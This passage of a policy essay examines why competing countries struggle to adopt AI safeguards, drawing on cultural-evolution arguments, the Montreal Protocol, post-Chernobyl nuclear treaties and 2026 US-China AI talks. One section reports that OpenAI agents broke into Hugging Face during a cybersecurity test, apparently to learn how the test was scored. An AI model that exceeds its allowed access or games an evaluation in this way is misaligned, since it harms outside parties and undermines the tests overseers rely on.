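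Limits on misuse depend on where the victims are. The hacking ability that led to the American restrictions of June 2026 threatened American networks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models stayed offline for several weeks, so the government accepted a delay to avoid a danger at home. China's assessments likewise test for content that its government considers dangerous in China. Neither government has as much reason to stop its developers' models from helping criminals who attack foreigners.

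Competition among countries gives the least support to limits on very dangerous training. Such limits can set a country back by months at the frontier, while the whole world benefits from avoiding an AI that nobody can control. The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, but its own share of such a catastrophe could still be large enough to justify the delay. By the condition above, however, the limits would not help it gain on other countries.

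### Only one world

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) describe a similar problem throughout human history in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They argue that competition between groups built cooperation within them, because groups that worked together well could take more from their surroundings and grow. Rules to protect a resource usually came later than the means to exploit it, as whaling treaties came after whaling ships. Such rules also develop most easily inside a society large enough to enforce them. Heavy fines for pollution, for example, are more common within countries than between them.

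By this reasoning, protecting the planet requires planet-wide rules, and selection could improve those rules only if many planet-sized societies competed. Waring and colleagues suggest that this might work if each society controlled its own planet, but "we have only one patch". The Price equation gives the same result. If the whole world is the group, there is no variance between groups, so the first term is zero. Only the change within the world remains, and it favours countries that do without a safeguard like the first one in the table.

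Waring and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, societies extend their cooperation voluntarily until they can manage shared dangers. In the other, competition over shared resources favours ever more aggressive societies and may end in war. They think the second has more evolutionary momentum, but acknowledge there is not yet enough evidence to say how realistic it is.

Countries that score higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, tend to emit more carbon per person. Waring and colleagues infer that selection probably favours emissions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the correlation does not establish that high emitters gained on other countries or that anyone copied them. They also expect selection to act much faster on companies than on nations, because there are some 300 million companies, which last less than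 20 years on average, and only about 200 nations, which last around 250. Companies also have less reason than a state to protect any particular territory. In AI, this would make voluntary safeguards at companies more fragile than national laws.

Another weakness of selection is that it can discard a bad rule only after the rule has harmed some countries and spared others. Suppose five countries each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster from which nobody in the world recovers. The chance that the world survives 20 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it does, the countries that spent least on prevention will look wisest. If one country eliminates its own risk, the world's chance rises to about 45%, but that country's rivals benefit as much as it does.

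### What governments can do that selection cannot

People can anticipate a disaster that has never happened. Waring and colleagues concede that models of cultural evolution leave out foresight, and that people may therefore solve shared problems more easily than the models predict. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* goes further by separating deliberate choice from the blind forces of random variation and natural selection, and arguing that people need policy-making to escape the effects of those forces.

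Foresight alone does not remove the incentive to rely on other countries' safeguards. If all 13 countries in the example agree to adopt the first safeguard, each gains 5. A country that then drops it no longer pays the cost of 3 or gains 2 at home, but it still gets 6 from the others' safeguards, so it ends up with 6. If the others respond by withholding trade worth 2, it gets only 4 and does better to keep the safeguard. The others can also pay a reluctant country to join. Its joining is worth 6 to them, so they could give it 2, which more than covers its loss of 1, and still gain 4.

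Governments have tried both methods, with different results, for the ozone layer and for nuclear power.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century.

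The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The country would still have gained about $1.4 trillion by making the same cuts alone, according to figures the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American chemical companies nevertheless wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and in 1986 they supported an international agreement.

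The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. A United Nations assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

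Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and air measurements were later used to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again.

The Montreal Protocol supports all three replies to Waring and colleagues, since governments acted on a forecast, reached an agreement and made trade and aid depend on it. But they had unusual advantages, because a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and the benefit to the largest producing country far exceeded its cost. Limits on AI training would require the leading countries to give up much more relative to what they can be sure of gaining. They would also be harder to monitor, since air sampling can detect CFC emissions but not a forbidden training run.

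### Nuclear safety after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactive particles. In September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. It entered into force the next month.

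Common rules for running reactors took much longer and were weaker. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in 1996. Members report on their own plants and question each other's reports, but the convention sets no penalties. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make countries upgrade existing plants. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

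Countries took the most expensive step, closing reactors, when richer states offered something in return. The European Union made closing older Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, and helped pay for it. Lithuania's two Chernobyl-type reactors had produced most of its electricity, but it closed them in 2004 and 2009. Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000 under an agreement with the Group of Seven that included aid. Russia, which was not seeking EU membership, modified its Chernobyl-type reactors and kept several running.

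The order of these measures fits the payoff test. Notification takes little effort and is useful to everyone, so states agreed to it within months. They resisted binding upgrades, which each owner of old reactors would have had to pay for. The case is weaker evidence of foresight than the Montreal Protocol, because the main agreements followed a disaster that the world survived.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and calls for a slowdown

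In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response.

The agents harmed another company based in the United States, so American authorities had a reason to act that they might not have had if the agents had attacked a foreign platform. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lacked adequate safeguards. People could also learn from the break-in because it was visible and caused no catastrophe, but the first serious loss of control may not be as mild.

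In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace the automation of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of coordination but did not yet ask for a slowdown, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Preparing those means would put a country at little disadvantage, so the test of rivalry would come when someone proposed using them.

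In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accepted that there was evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but were less convinced by other claims in the letter. They recommended policies they thought worthwhile even if governments never decided to slow AI down.

During the year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved from supporting regulation in general to proposing a detailed plan. In June he called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

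David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would benefit the established companies it was supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but this does not settle whether the training is dangerous. Foreign competition is a harder problem because the waiting period would recur with each much stronger model. If the American lead is about four months, two 60-day waits would use it up unless China also slowed down.

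Amodei had recognised this difficulty earlier, telling ChinaTalk in an interview that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have good reason to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. Anthropic has argued that democracies must keep their lead, which rests largely on computing power. A longer lead would leave more time for precautions, as in the race models, but only if the leader used that time to take them. The campaign group Pause AI proposes to avoid the problem with a treaty that also binds China.

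### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, and that former American officials valued the talks partly for what the US government could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders signed nothing on safeguards.

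The United States and China made more progress in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes experts who saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but considered mistrust the main obstacle. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that after Xi's visit to the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

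Some of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* gives the example of a 2017 Chinese plan, which an English translation presented as an ambition to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, wrote that China wanted to become one centre among others. Better translation would help, but it would not let either country check what the other was training.

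Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. By late November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how this would work. Their next meeting is due in mid-December in Miami.

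The incident channel resembles the notification convention that followed Chernobyl. It requires little sacrifice and helps both countries avoid a crisis. The military agreement also benefits both, since neither wants a machine to start a war. They have announced nothing that limits the training of dangerous models, the area where a country acting alone would give up the most.

The United States also controls advanced chips, which China wants, but it has not used them as the Montreal Protocol used trade. A country could escape the protocol's trade limits by joining it. The chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and as long as they apply regardless of China's safety rules, they give China no reason to adopt stricter ones. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, which now cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing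 power.
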